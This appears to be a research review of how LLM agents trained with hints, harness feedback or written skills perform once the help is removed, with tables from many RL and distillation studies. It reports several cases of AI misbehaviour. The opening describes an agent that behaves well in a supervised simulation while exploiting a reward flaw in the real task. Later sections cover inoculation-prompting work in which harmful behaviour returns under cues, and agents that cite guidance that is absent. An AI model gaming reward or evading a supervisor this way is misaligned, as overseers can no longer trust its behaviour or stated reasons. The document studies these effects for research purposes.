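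Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small environment with a real task and a simulated version of it. In both, the agent could do the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward for a higher score. If the agent entered the real task, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation and aborted the task if the policy would exploit the flaw there. Q-learning chose the real task and exploited the flaw in both versions, so the supervisor kept aborting the task. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task, which earned the highest reward. Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs.

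A policy that ignores interventions can't come to depend on them, but the result that Q-learning ignores interventions covers only those that the agent doesn't observe before it acts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this condition explicit in its own analysis of the same setting, where the agent's decision can't depend on the result of the modification. An agent reads a hint before choosing its next action, which makes the hint part of the agent's situation, so the result doesn't show that Q-learning prevents dependence on hints.

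Langlois and Everitt explain why this matters with a grid world in which drinking a bottle of whisky makes most of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning drinks the whisky when the randomness counts as a change to its actions, but they point out that it would learn to avoid the whisky if the randomness counted as part of the environment. By the same reasoning, Q-learning would take stall warnings into account and learn that a stall followed by a warning is worth 0.7.

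The theorems don't cover policy gradients. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, in an environment that tended to select the actions the policy was least likely to choose. REINFORCE behaved differently from all the other algorithms, and they left a full explanation to future work. Their results therefore leave it unclear what GRPO would learn if a coach replaced the agent's actions with others. When a hint only adds text, the harness executes the action the agent chose, so the ordinary policy gradient applies and the incentives in the stall example hold.

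### Can shared weights carry the skill across?

The argument for dependence is weakest on generalisation. An agent that learns to check the calling code after a warning has learned something useful about debugging, and it may do the same in bare runs because the same weights operate there. Lee and Brumley claim that the policy learns to depend on coaching "rather than" to reach the capability directly, but training could do some of both.

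There is some direct evidence that a model can absorb guidance into its weights. In *PATS*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a household text game, with written advice in its prompt, and trained a copy without the advice. They then took 24 successful runs that the original model had produced with the advice, and measured how likely the trained models were to write the same text with and without the advice in view. The gap between those two likelihoods is close to a per-token measure of hint reliance, and it had shrunk by 38.3% after 50 training steps. The model trained with advice was also more likely than the copy to write those runs when neither had the advice. It succeeded more often without advice as well (23% against 18%), but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The model still benefited from seeing the advice, which raised its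 success rate to 34%. The test covered only two games, and Shi and colleagues don't claim that the result generalizes.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, suggest when this kind of transfer should happen. They trained a small model on maths problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Half of the training problems came with the opening of a correct solution, and the other half were the same problems without it. The model improved on both versions. Qu and colleagues explain that the opening puts the model in a position from which it can learn to finish the solution, after which it only needs to reach a similar position by itself. Models that reason at length often go back over earlier steps, so their guided attempts also pass through positions that an unguided attempt could reach.

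To test this explanation, Qu and colleagues told the model to continue from the opening without repeating or mentioning any of it, which should reduce the overlap between guided and unguided attempts. As they predicted, the model then did better on problems with the opening but worse on problems without it. The instruction could have changed the model's reasoning in other ways, but the result shows that training can improve performance with hints while worsening performance without them. Half of the training was unguided, so the experiment can't show how much would have transferred from guided training alone.

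Another result suggests that transfer has a limited range. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with versions that add pseudocode or the key algorithmic idea to the training problems. The hinted versions reached a success rate of about 60% on those problems in 60 to 70 steps, compared with 170 for ordinary GRPO. At that point, all the versions did about equally well on close variants of the training problems, but the hints didn't help the model apply what it had learned to more distant ones.

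*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) argues more strongly against dependence. It reports that a model trained with gradually withdrawn hints averaged 62.6, compared with 60.8 for a model whose hints stayed fixed, and concludes that models don't become dependent on hints. But gradual withdrawal should also do better if fixed hints cause dependence, so the result is consistent with dependence too.

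#### When a behaviour stays tied to its cue

A policy uses the same weights with and without hints, but what it learns with them may not carry over to episodes without them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, though it still often wrote in capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so training put little pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

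The policy gradient has a similar property. When an action with probability π appears in a successful attempt, the update that makes it more likely is proportional to 1 − π. If a hint already makes the right action 95% likely, this factor is only 0.05, compared with 0.9 if the action is 10% likely. Tan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed examples, so the training data always contained the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the action before the algorithm can reinforce it, so the average update is proportional to π × (1 − π), which is greatest when π is 50%. A hint can therefore help the agent learn an action that it would rarely try, but the agent learns little if the hint makes the action almost certain.

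Later work on the same technique suggests when a behaviour will appear without its original cue. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful advice with a prompt telling them to be malicious. The smaller of their two models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Other prompts also brought the behaviour back to varying degrees. The best predictor of how much it returned was how closely a prompt reproduced the model's internal activations from training, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.92 across two behaviours and two model sizes. Similarity in wording was a much worse predictor, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.67.

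These results are correlations, and they concern unwanted habits in chat models rather than agents' skills. If they carry over, a skill learned after a stall warning will appear in a bare run when the agent reaches a similar internal state without the warning. To reach that state, the agent would probably have to notice on its own that it was repeating the same mistake. The harness did this during training, so the agent was under little pressure to learn it.

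In the stall example, bare training that reduced stalls to 10% of episodes would give a success rate of 73%. An agent that trained with warnings and still stalled in 40% of its episodes could match this only if it recovered from about 63% of its stalls without a warning, up from 10% before training. Seven-eighths of the warning's benefit would have to transfer to bare episodes through the shared weights. Less would have to transfer if the agent also learned to stall less often, which is more likely if training includes some bare episodes, where avoiding a stall still earns the full 0.7. Transfer is least plausible when the hint contains facts about one task, because a walkthrough for one game is little help with a game the agent hasn't seen.

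## What happens when the hints are removed after training?

In most published tests, a trained agent does worse without the hints it trained with, but still much better than it did before training. The same agent can show both a large drop when the hints are removed and a large gain from training, so the drop alone does not show that training with hints did harm.

### Dependence and transfer

Let *m*₀ be the model before training and *m*₁ the same model after training with hints. As before, *h*₁ is the harness with hints on and *h*₀ is the harness with them off. Then

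dependence = *S*(*m*₁, *h*₁) − *S*(*m*₁, *h*₀)

transfer = *S*(*m*₁, *h*₀) − *S*(*m*₀, *h*₀)

In the stall example, the agent trained with warnings ended at 79% with them and 52% without them, the same as its score without warnings before training. Its dependence is 27 points and its transfer is zero. An agent that improved from 5% to 50% without hints, and reached 80% with them, would have a larger dependence, 30 points, but also a transfer of 45 points.

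Interpreting these figures takes two more scores. The first is the untrained model's score with hints. Untrained models also do worse when hints are removed, so only growth in the gap between scores with and without hints can be a result of training. The second is the score without hints of a copy that also trained without them, which shows how well the agent could have done if the developer hadn't used hints. An agent can have no dependence and a large transfer and still do worse than that copy.

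### A student that learns to use its harness

The most detailed test of removing hints comes from Choi and colleagues, who trained small models by on-policy distillation. In this method, a small model (the student) attempts the tasks, and a larger model (the teacher) supplies the response it would have given at each point the student reaches. The student learns to imitate those responses and gets no reward for finishing a task, so the results don't directly test the argument about reinforcement learning.

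On ALFWorld, the student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B. The harness stayed on throughout training. It showed state-tracking lines, such as the agent's location and what it was holding, at every step, and added monitoring lines only when the agent repeated a failed action or stalled.

Choi and colleagues' own method, Harness-Aware Distillation, gets two responses from the teacher at each point, one with the harness lines and one without. Where the two actions differ, the student learns to prefer the one chosen with the lines, unless that action contradicts the harness's records, for example by using an object that the agent isn't holding. The teacher's two actions differed at 15.5% of the points on ALFWorld, partly because of random sampling. The method is therefore designed to teach the student to use the harness, which Choi and colleagues expect to stay in place after training.

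They then tested each model on 134 unseen tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent and differences in points.

| Model | With harness | Without harness | Fall on removal | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 9.7 | 3.0 | 6.7 | – |
| Teacher | 51.5 | 38.1 | 13.4 | – |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 47.0 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 28.4 |
| Harness-Aware Distillation | 63.4 | 40.3 | 23.1 | 37.3 |

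The student trained with Harness-Aware Distillation lost the most points when the harness was removed, but it also had the largest transfer. Students trained with three other distillation methods lost 6 to 19 points and had transfers of 22 to 31 points. Without the harness, the Harness-Aware Distillation student did about as well as its teacher, a model more than four times its size, so its large loss doesn't mean it failed to learn.

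It is less clear whether training made the student more reliant on the harness. On unseen household tasks, removing the harness lowered the untrained student's score by 6.7 points and the trained student's by 23.1. But the untrained student had few successes to lose, and it lost about 70% of them, compared with 36% for the trained one. On 140 further tasks from ALFWorld's "seen" set, removal lowered the trained student's score by 13.6 points and the untrained student's by 14.3. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the harness added 16.7 points to an untrained student's score and only 5.6 to a trained one's. The larger drop after training on unseen household tasks is therefore not a general effect of the method.

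A model that learns to use the harness can still do much worse without it. When Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma models, their method again did best with the harness, at 37.3% on unseen tasks. Without it, the success rate fell to 23.9%, while a rival distillation method fell only from 32.1% to 29.9%. A developer who planned to run the student model without the harness would have done better with the rival method, though by only eight tasks out of 134.

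### Bookkeeping and warnings

Choi and colleagues also hid one part of the harness at a time. On unseen tasks, hiding the stall and failure messages lowered the success rate from 63.4% to 56.0%, while hiding the state-tracking lines lowered it to 37.3%. Most of the drop therefore came from losing a record of the situation rather than the warnings.

Across seen and unseen tasks combined, the student solved 157 of 274 with the full harness and 138 without the warnings. Without state tracking, it solved 107 whether or not it received warnings. The warnings therefore helped it solve 19 more tasks, but only when it also had the state-tracking lines. A warning may help only if the agent can also see what to do differently. In one episode, the student put a cup in a microwave and tried to heat it with empty hands, which the game doesn't allow. After a stall warning, it took the cup out, and once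 the harness listed the cup as held, the student heated it.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the student absorbed part of the warnings' feedback into its weights but still read the state from the harness. The results are consistent with this, but the warnings also appeared on fewer steps, and there is no measurement of how much hiding them would hurt an untrained student. The small loss could mean only that the warnings never helped much. The two groups also don't fully separate facts from nudges, because the state-tracking group includes the step counter and its instruction to finish when few steps remain.

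The student also became better at avoiding stalls, although it trained with stall warnings. With the harness on, the share of its episodes free of stalls and repeated failures rose from 20% before training to 76% after. It escaped 60% of the stalls it entered, up from 47%. This does little to address the worry that warnings remove the incentive to avoid stalls, because that worry concerns training with rewards, and this student was trained by distillation. It learned to copy a teacher that got through 65% of its own episodes without stalls or repeated failures, and distillation trains the student to copy the teacher whether or not a warning would have rescued the episode.

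### Agents trained by reward

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, come closer to the case that matters for reinforcement learning. They turned ALFWorld's text commands into tool calls and built three harnesses. The low harness describes each tool in one line. The middle harness also lists the tools that would currently work at every turn. The high harness adds an explanation of each tool's preconditions to the prompt and reports what the agent is carrying at every turn.

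They trained two Qwen2.5 models in each harness with GRPO and with GiGPO, a variant that also assigns credit to individual steps by comparing what happened after different attempts passed through the same state. The agents received a reward of 10 for completing a task and a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action. The table shows success rates on 274 test tasks.

| Model and algorithm | Low harness throughout | Low in training, high in testing | High harness throughout |
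|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0% | 59.6% | 69.7% |
| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6% | 67.6% | 82.1% |
| 7B, GRPO | 55.6% | 55.4% | 77.9% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |

For the 7B model trained with GRPO, training in the high harness beat adding it after training by 22.5 points, and the gap for the middle harness was 20.7 points. With GiGPO, the gaps were only 4.7 and 3.4 points, so the large gaps don't hold for reinforcement learning in general.

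The 31 tasks that require the agent to examine an object under a lamp account for nearly half of the 20.7-point gap. The 7B model solved 18% of them before training, none after GRPO training in the low harness, and 86% after GRPO training in the middle harness. It reached 75% after GiGPO training in the low harness, so the help wasn't necessary for learning these tasks. The model seems to have lost a skill during the low-harness GRPO run, for reasons that may have little to do with hints.

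Training without help also changed how the 7B model responded to help later. Before training, moving from the low harness to the high one raised its success rate from 7% to 29%. After GRPO training in the low harness, the same move made no difference. The agent had apparently learned to act without the extra information and no longer used it.

None of these gaps measures dependence, because Kim and colleagues tested agents trained with rich help only in the harness they had trained in. Measuring dependence would require testing those agents in the low harness, and the appendix has no such results. The agent trained in the low harness scored 55.6% there, but the published results don't show how the agent that scored 77.9% in the high harness would do in the low one. If it scored 75%, training with help would be the better way to produce an agent that works without it. It might also score 30%,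 far below the agent that trained in the low harness.

### A removal test with rewards

*SkillScaffold* (2026) tests the effect of removing skills after training with Evolving-RL, an earlier method that trains an agent by reward while giving it skills, which are written advice drawn from the agent's own experience. The comparison uses Qwen3-8B and reports the average success rate on each benchmark.

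| Agent | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without advice | 16.1% | 35.6% |
| Untrained, with advice | 13.4% | 36.8% |
| GRPO, trained and tested without advice | 36.5% | 85.6% |
| Evolving-RL, tested with advice | 41.8% | 74.8% |
| Evolving-RL, tested without advice | 27.7% | 77.0% |

On WebShop, the dependence is 14.1 points and the transfer is 11.6. The untrained model did slightly worse with advice than without it, so the dependence probably arose during training. The drop under Harness-Aware Distillation is weaker evidence that training created dependence, because removal also lowered the untrained models' scores there.

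On ALFWorld, removing the advice raised the score by about two points, so the agent showed no sign of depending on it. Transfer was also large there, at 41.4 points. But on both benchmarks, the agent trained with advice and tested without it scored almost nine points lower than the agent trained with GRPO and no advice. On ALFWorld, a developer who checked only whether the score fell when the advice was removed would have missed this gap.

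The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advice, because Evolving-RL differs from plain GRPO in other ways and the untrained model may have received different advice. Skills are also general guidance for a kind of task, whereas a stall warning responds to what happens during a run. Even so, of these results, the WebShop one comes closest to the outcome Lee and Brumley warn about.

### When the tools change

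Other parts of the harness can also change after training. Kim and colleagues changed the tools as well, but kept the household tasks the same. In a mild version, they renamed every tool and its parameters. In a stronger version, they also merged the 13 tools into five, so that a call to "Go" became a call to "ReceptacleControl" with "navigate_to" as one of its settings. The prompt described the new tools, but the agents got no practice with them.

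After the stronger change, the success rate of the 7B agents trained with GiGPO fell from 81.0% to 33.2% in the low harness, from 83.0% to 37.8% in the middle one, and from 86.9% to 69.6% in the high one. The agents in the two less informative harnesses often called tools that didn't exist, such as "GoTo". About 81% and 75% of their calls had an invalid format, compared with 4% in the high harness. The 7B agent trained with GRPO in the low harness solved 2.7% of the tasks with the new tools, while the untrained model solved 13.5%. In WebShop, a similar change lowered a 3B agent's performance by 21 points with little help and by 3 points with more.

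These tests favour informative harnesses and count against the idea that help during training always produces a brittle agent. But each agent kept its own harness during the test, so the agent with the high harness still had long explanations of the new tools. Those explanations help even without training, since the untrained 7B model solved 35.8% of the tasks with the new tools in the high harness and 13.5% in the low one. More help wasn't always better. Among the 7B agents trained with GRPO, the one in the middle harness solved 63.6% of the tasks after the stronger change, while the one in the high harness solved 53.0%.

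### Behaviour that stays tied to an instruction

Inoculation prompting has the opposite goal from training with hints, which succeeds only if the skill remains after the hints are removed. A developer who has to train on data with an unwanted trait adds an instruction to show the trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use, so that the trait won't appear. Research shows that this often works, as it did for the model trained on Spanish answers.

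Wichers and colleagues (2025), who developed the same technique in parallel, found that the instructions that bring out a trait most strongly before training also suppress it best afterwards. If the same holds for useful skills, agents trained with the hints that make the right action most likely will retain the least skill once the hints are removed, as the gradient account in the previous section would predict.

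A trait that seldom appears may still be present. Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without an instruction, the model showed none of the broader bad behaviour that such training can cause. The instruction "You are evil" brought that behaviour back, and so, to some degree, did "You write secure code", even though it asks for the opposite of what the model had learned. This second instruction shares few words with the one used in training, which fits what Kwon and colleagues found about internal states.

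*Conditional misalignment* (2026) made this the main objection to the technique. It reports that after inoculation, mixing in harmless data or further training on harmless data, a model can still behave badly in response to cues that are hard to predict. Later work has tried to narrow the range of cues. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) added a password to the training instruction. The correct password brought out the unwanted trait more strongly than any alternative tested, but the trait could still appear without it.

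If agents' skills behave in the same way, a run without hints could understate what an agent has learned from training with them. The agent might have the skill but use it only when something in its context resembles the hint. For a developer who wants an agent that works alone, this is practically the same as not having the skill. The difference matters to an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, because another prompt might bring the skill out. These experiments show that behaviour can stay tied to a cue, but they don't measure how often this happens to agents.

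### Missing skill or unfamiliar input?

An agent may do worse without hints because it never learned to do without help what it did with them. Or it may have the skill but perform poorly because its input no longer looks like its training data. The first problem requires different training, while the second might need only a change of format or a little practice.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, ran an experiment that helps separate the two. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, each on its own successful runs produced with written skills in context, and either kept the skill text in the training input or deleted it. They tested every version without the text, so only the models trained with it faced an unfamiliar input.

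Those models still improved a great deal. The smaller one rose from 39.4% to 76.3% on ALFWorld and from 6.8% to 35.4% on WebShop. Deleting the text from the training input added only another 3.8 to 8.0 points across the two models and three benchmarks, so the unfamiliar input lowered scores, but most of the improvement remained.

Deleting the text also taught the models to cite guidance that wasn't there, because the successful runs still contained remarks such as "According to the task guidance, I need to create it". The models referred to absent guidance in 12.2% to 46.0% of their test runs, compared with at most 2.2% for models trained with the text. This makes an agent's stated reasons less reliable, even when its actions are right.

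In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) report a larger fall, which has several causes. They trained models to answer questions about software repositories. Their full harness provides tools, a record of progress, a fixed workflow and checks on draft answers. They fine-tuned a 9B model on complete runs that GPT-5.5 had produced in this harness. The fine-tuned model scored 62.2 out of 100 in the full harness but only 16.5 with tools alone, where it had scored 59.9 before fine-tuning. The dependence is 45.7 points and the transfer is −43.4.

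But a copy fine-tuned on runs that GPT-5.5 had produced with tools alone scored only 32.5 with tools alone. Its training and test harnesses matched, so some other fault in the training must have lowered its score by 27 points. The mismatch explains at most the remaining 16. When Yang and colleagues divided the full-harness runs into single decisions and added written reasoning for the judgments that the harness had been making, the model scored 72.0 with tools alone. The two recipes also differ in the amount of text and the number of updates, so the written reasoning may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the comparison shows that training on runs from the same harness can either sharply lower a model's score or substantially raise it.

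Kim and colleagues further trained a 3B agent from the low harness in a richer one, using a fifth as much training as it had originally received. With GiGPO, its success rate rose from 69.3% to 71.5% in the middle harness and from 67.6% to 75.9% in the high one. Agents trained in those harnesses from the start were still 11.7 and 6.2 points ahead. This gap suggests that the retrained agents had lacked more than familiarity with the new input, which a little practice should have supplied. The evidence is only indirect, because the experiment added help instead of removing it.

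A missing skill is also the more likely explanation for much of the drop in performance of Choi and colleagues' ALFWorld student. Their harness shows its lines only in the latest turn, so removing them leaves most of the agent's input unchanged. The untrained student and the teacher also did worse without the lines, though neither had trained with them. All three probably had trouble keeping track of places and objects over as many as 30 steps.

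Unfamiliar input can still cause large losses, as the merged tools did for agents that had handled the same household tasks well. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that its agents kept an advantage over other agents in two outside harnesses but scored lower there than in their own. In those cases, though, the interface itself had changed. Removing a few lines of text is a smaller change, and in the experiment of Liu and colleagues it lowered scores by no more than eight points. An agent that loses 20 points or more after such a removal most likely still needs the help. This dependence isn't inevitable, since some methods withdraw help by design, and *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes models that do as well or better without the harness after such training.

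## How can training use hints, or exclude them, without creating dependence?

The surest way to avoid dependence on hints is to train without them, but an agent may then learn nothing from hard tasks. Several methods use hints during training so that the agent can learn from these tasks, then remove them for testing. The resulting models score roughly one to four points higher than models trained the same way without hints. None of these methods sends a message partway through a rewarded attempt, so they provide only indirect evidence about stall warnings and other mid-episode hints.

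### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

In GRPO, if attempt *i* in a group earns reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) / (*s* + ε)

where *R̄* is the group's average reward, *s* is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and all eight attempts fail. Every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the update changes nothing.

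Now suppose a hint helps three of the eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantage is 1.29 for each success and −0.77 for each failure. The update makes the actions in the three successes more likely and those in the five failures less likely.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, this is 0.8%. Without hints, the trainer would need a group of about 700 attempts for an even chance of seeing at least one success. A hint that raises *p* to 0.375 raises the probability for a group of eight to 98%. But a hint that is too strong can make all eight attempts succeed, and the model then learns nothing, just as when all eight fail.

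In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 15,000 maths problems. With ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B failed every attempt at 40.2% of the problems during training, compared with 1.3% for the stronger Qwen3-4B. Trainers can skip such problems and sample others, but this shifts training towards problems that the model can already solve.

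### Guidance for a second attempt

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used hints to train software agents based on Qwen2.5-72B. The agent first tries to fix an issue alone, and unit tests check the result. If the tests fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes guidance from the issue, the error output and the reference fix. The guidance contains a plan, an explanation of the error, and the files and places to edit. The agent then starts again with this guidance, so the hint comes between attempts. In 817 coding environments, guidance raised the share of successful attempts from 16.9% to 20.3%.

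Agent-RLVR uses direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO. DPO takes two attempts at the same task and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Agent-RLVR pairs each guided success with an unguided failure. The published algorithm stores each pair with only the issue description as the prompt, so the model learns to produce the guided solution without seeing the guidance.

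Da and colleagues trained the agent with one pass over 8,186 attempts, half of them successful, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified without guidance. It solved 9.4% of the tasks before training, 19.8% after training without the guided pairs, and 22.4% after training with them. The 2.6-point gain from guidance (13 of 500 tasks) is smaller than the reported standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the guided version also had more pairs to learn from. When the agent had 32 tries at each task, the gap was 4.2 points, with 38.4% solved after training with the guided pairs and 34.2% without them.

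With ordinary fine-tuning, the agent did worse when its training data included guided successes. It solved 16.8% of the tasks, compared with 20.8% when it learned only from unguided attempts. Da and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the guidance prompt, which would be a form of dependence.

### Partial solutions in the question

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, put part of the solution into the question when training on maths problems that the model answers in a single reply. They selected about 26,000 problems that a small model seldom solved and added the first half of the written solution to each. They kept only the problems that the model still failed at least half the time. After 100 steps of GRPO, they cut the hint to the first quarter of the solution and trained for another 1,900 steps. The partial solution stays in the question during both the model's attempt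 and the training update.

The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks, with no hints during testing.

| Training of Nemotron-1.5B | Steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.1 |
| GRPO without hints | 2,000 | 60.4 |
| Half the solution throughout | 2,000 | 60.3 |
| Half, then a quarter | 1,100 | 61.1 |
| Half, then a quarter | 2,000 | 63.3 |

Li and colleagues found that a model given half the solution throughout training did no better than one given no hints. Reducing the help during training improved results, but reducing it to nothing brought no further gain.

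This may be because a quarter of the solution helps very little. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 of the problems without a hint, 3,155 with a quarter of the solution, and 143 with half of it. So for 95% of the training, the model worked on problems almost as hard as the originals, which probably helped it apply what it learned to questions without hints.

### Hints that the model writes, or learns to write

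SAGE, a method from Liao and colleagues, gives hints only when every attempt in a group fails. The model then reads the reference solution and writes itself a short plan that leaves out the answer. All the attempts in the next group see the same plan. If they all fail too, the model writes a more detailed plan, up to a third level of detail. The hint comes before the attempt and stays in the context for the update. As the model improves, fewer groups fail completely, so hints become rarer without a schedule.

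HiLL, the method that Xia and colleagues developed, trains a second model to write the hints. When a whole group fails, this hint writer receives the problem, one of the failed attempts and the reference solution. It writes four hints, and the first model makes eight attempts with each. The hint writer's reward for a usable hint is

(chance of a mixed group) × exp(−reliance / 0.3)

where reliance is the per-token version of hint reliance, and negative values count as zero. A reliance of 0.1 therefore reduces the reward by 28%. The penalty applies only to the hint writer. The model that solves the problems gets its usual reward for a correct answer, and training uses the group with the best hint.

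Both studies trained models for 500 steps on the same 15,000 problems and tested them without hints. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six maths benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 | 65.8 |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 | 68.7 |
| Hints from GPT-5.2 (Scaf-GRPO) | 21.5 | 41.0 | 68.5 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 | – |
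| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 | – |

The reliance penalty added 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen2.5, which supports the argument that hints with low reliance transfer better. Hints from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than any of the three, did no better than no hints. Liao and colleagues suggest those hints may have revealed too much. They ran this comparison themselves using an earlier method, Scaf-GRPO, which also mixes hinted and unhinted attempts in one group, so the source of the hints may not be the only reason for the poor result.

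The gains look smaller once you account for the extra computation. On Qwen2.5, SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO, and each HiLL step took about 2.6 times as long as a GRPO step. On Llama, a HiLL step took 3.8 times as long. Neither study gave ordinary GRPO equal computing time. A faster version of SAGE, which sets the hint level from the model's success rate in the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO, and the three models trained with it scored 23.0, 41.9 and 68.9. Both studies reported the best of several saved versions of each model, chosen by score on these same benchmarks, so the trained models' scores are probably all a little high.

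With the penalty, HiLL's hint writer produced shorter hints with fewer formulas. For one geometry problem, it suggested in 18 words that the model express the intersection using a parameter and then eliminate that parameter. Without the penalty, it wrote 108 words that set up the coordinates and equations. But a hint can leak information about the answer even when the model relies on it little. Another hint, for a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, mentioned "a result just above 25", when the correct answer is exactly 25. The penalty didn't prevent this leak, though the model seldom used it, since only about one in eight attempts with the hint succeeded.

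### Withdrawing help during training

Only one of these methods, Guided-OPD, changes how much help a multi-turn agent gets within a run. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*. Before each turn, a random draw determines whether the student or a larger teacher model acts. The teacher takes every turn at the start of training, and its share falls to zero over the first 200 of 250 steps, so the student acts alone for the last 50.

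A teacher that takes over a turn gives more help than a hint does, because the student doesn't have to act on any advice. The student also learns by distillation, not from rewards. On its own turns, it becomes more likely to produce responses to which the teacher assigns high probability, and on the teacher's turns, it learns to reproduce what the teacher wrote.

The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B when it acts alone. The success rate is an average over WebShop, the science game ScienceWorld, and ALFWorld's seen and unseen tasks. The partial-credit score covers only WebShop and ScienceWorld.

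| Teacher's share of turns | Success rate | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 32.3 |
| Fixed at 25% | 16.1% | 34.4 |
| Fixed at 50% | 15.6% | 35.2 |
| Fixed at 75% | 14.8% | 35.9 |
| Falls exponentially | 15.8% | 34.4 |
| Falls in a straight line | 17.0% | 36.1 |
| Falls slowly, then fast, then slowly | 19.9% | 37.9 |

When the teacher's share of help was fixed, a larger share came with higher partial credit but fewer completed tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the student learned to imitate the teacher's intermediate steps without learning to recover from its own mistakes. The drops in completed tasks are small enough to be due to chance, but dependence on the teacher would also produce them.

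The timing of the withdrawal also mattered. An exponential decline, which removes most of the help early, raised partial credit by about two points but did not raise the success rate above that of training without the teacher's turns. About 60% of the gain from the best schedule came from ALFWorld's seen tasks, where success rose from 23.6% to 32.9%. Success in WebShop rose only from 11.0% to 11.8%.

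A harness could withdraw hints in the same way by sending each stall warning with a probability that falls during training. The QuestA results suggest that removing the last of the help may matter little if that help is already weak. But a stall warning can still be strong help late in training, as in the stall example, and in that case it would be safer to end training with a period of episodes without hints.

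### Using hints to choose the tasks

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to choose training tasks for multi-turn agents. A single model acts as both designer and agent. As the designer, it writes a game or tool-use task as a Python program, with a hint that may give the main idea but not the answer. As the agent, it plays the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. A large gap in average reward means the agent could solve the task but hasn't yet learned to do so alone. A small gap means the task is either easy already or too hard even with help.

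This gap makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how close the task is to a target difficulty, where the agent wins 40–60% of the time.

The published algorithm trains the agent only on unhinted plays, using them alone to calculate its advantages, and uses the hinted plays only to score the designer. In the games setting, the agent plays each task 64 times without the hint and 16 times with it, so a fifth of its episodes are used only to measure the gap between hinted and unhinted results. The hints still influence the agent indirectly, because they affect the choice of tasks and because the agent and the designer share the same weights.

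A 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight unrelated benchmarks of maths, science, code and reasoning rose from 50.2 before training to 58.3 after 400 rounds. Training on the better of two fixed sets of tasks raised it to 53.0. Much of the advantage over the fixed sets probably comes from the constant supply of new tasks. Liu and colleagues report that choosing tasks by the hint gap worked better than choosing them by a score based on recent learning progress, but both versions kept hints out of the agent's updates, so the comparison doesn't show whether excluding hints helped.

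### How to credit a success that used a hint

The methods differ in when the help arrives and in what the model has in view during the update.

| Method | Tasks | When help arrives | What the update conditions on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-RLVR | Multi-step coding | Before a second attempt | The issue without the guidance |
| QuestA | Single-reply maths | Before the attempt | The question with the partial solution |
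| SAGE | Single-reply maths | Before a new group of attempts | The question with the hint |
| HiLL | Single-reply maths | Before a new group of attempts | The question with the hint |
| Guided-OPD | Multi-turn games and shopping | During the run, as whole turns | The run so far, including the teacher's turns |
| SPADE | Multi-turn games and tool use | Before the attempt | Unhinted plays only |

Lee and Brumley recommend training only on episodes without hints, and they designed ExploitBench so that a trainer can switch off the nudges and otherwise use the same environment for training and testing. They support this rule with an argument rather than an experiment, but ordinary GRPO also trains without hints, so the comparisons above test the rule in other settings. On maths, training without hints scored one to three points lower than SAGE, HiLL and QuestA. But in the WebShop and ALFWorld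 comparison with Evolving-RL, the agent trained without advice scored almost nine points higher when both agents worked without advice.

Training without hints is also more practical when the grader gives partial credit. If eight attempts at an ExploitBench task all fail to take control of the program, they may still earn different numbers of the benchmark's sixteen flags. A reward that counts flags would then give GRPO different scores to compare.

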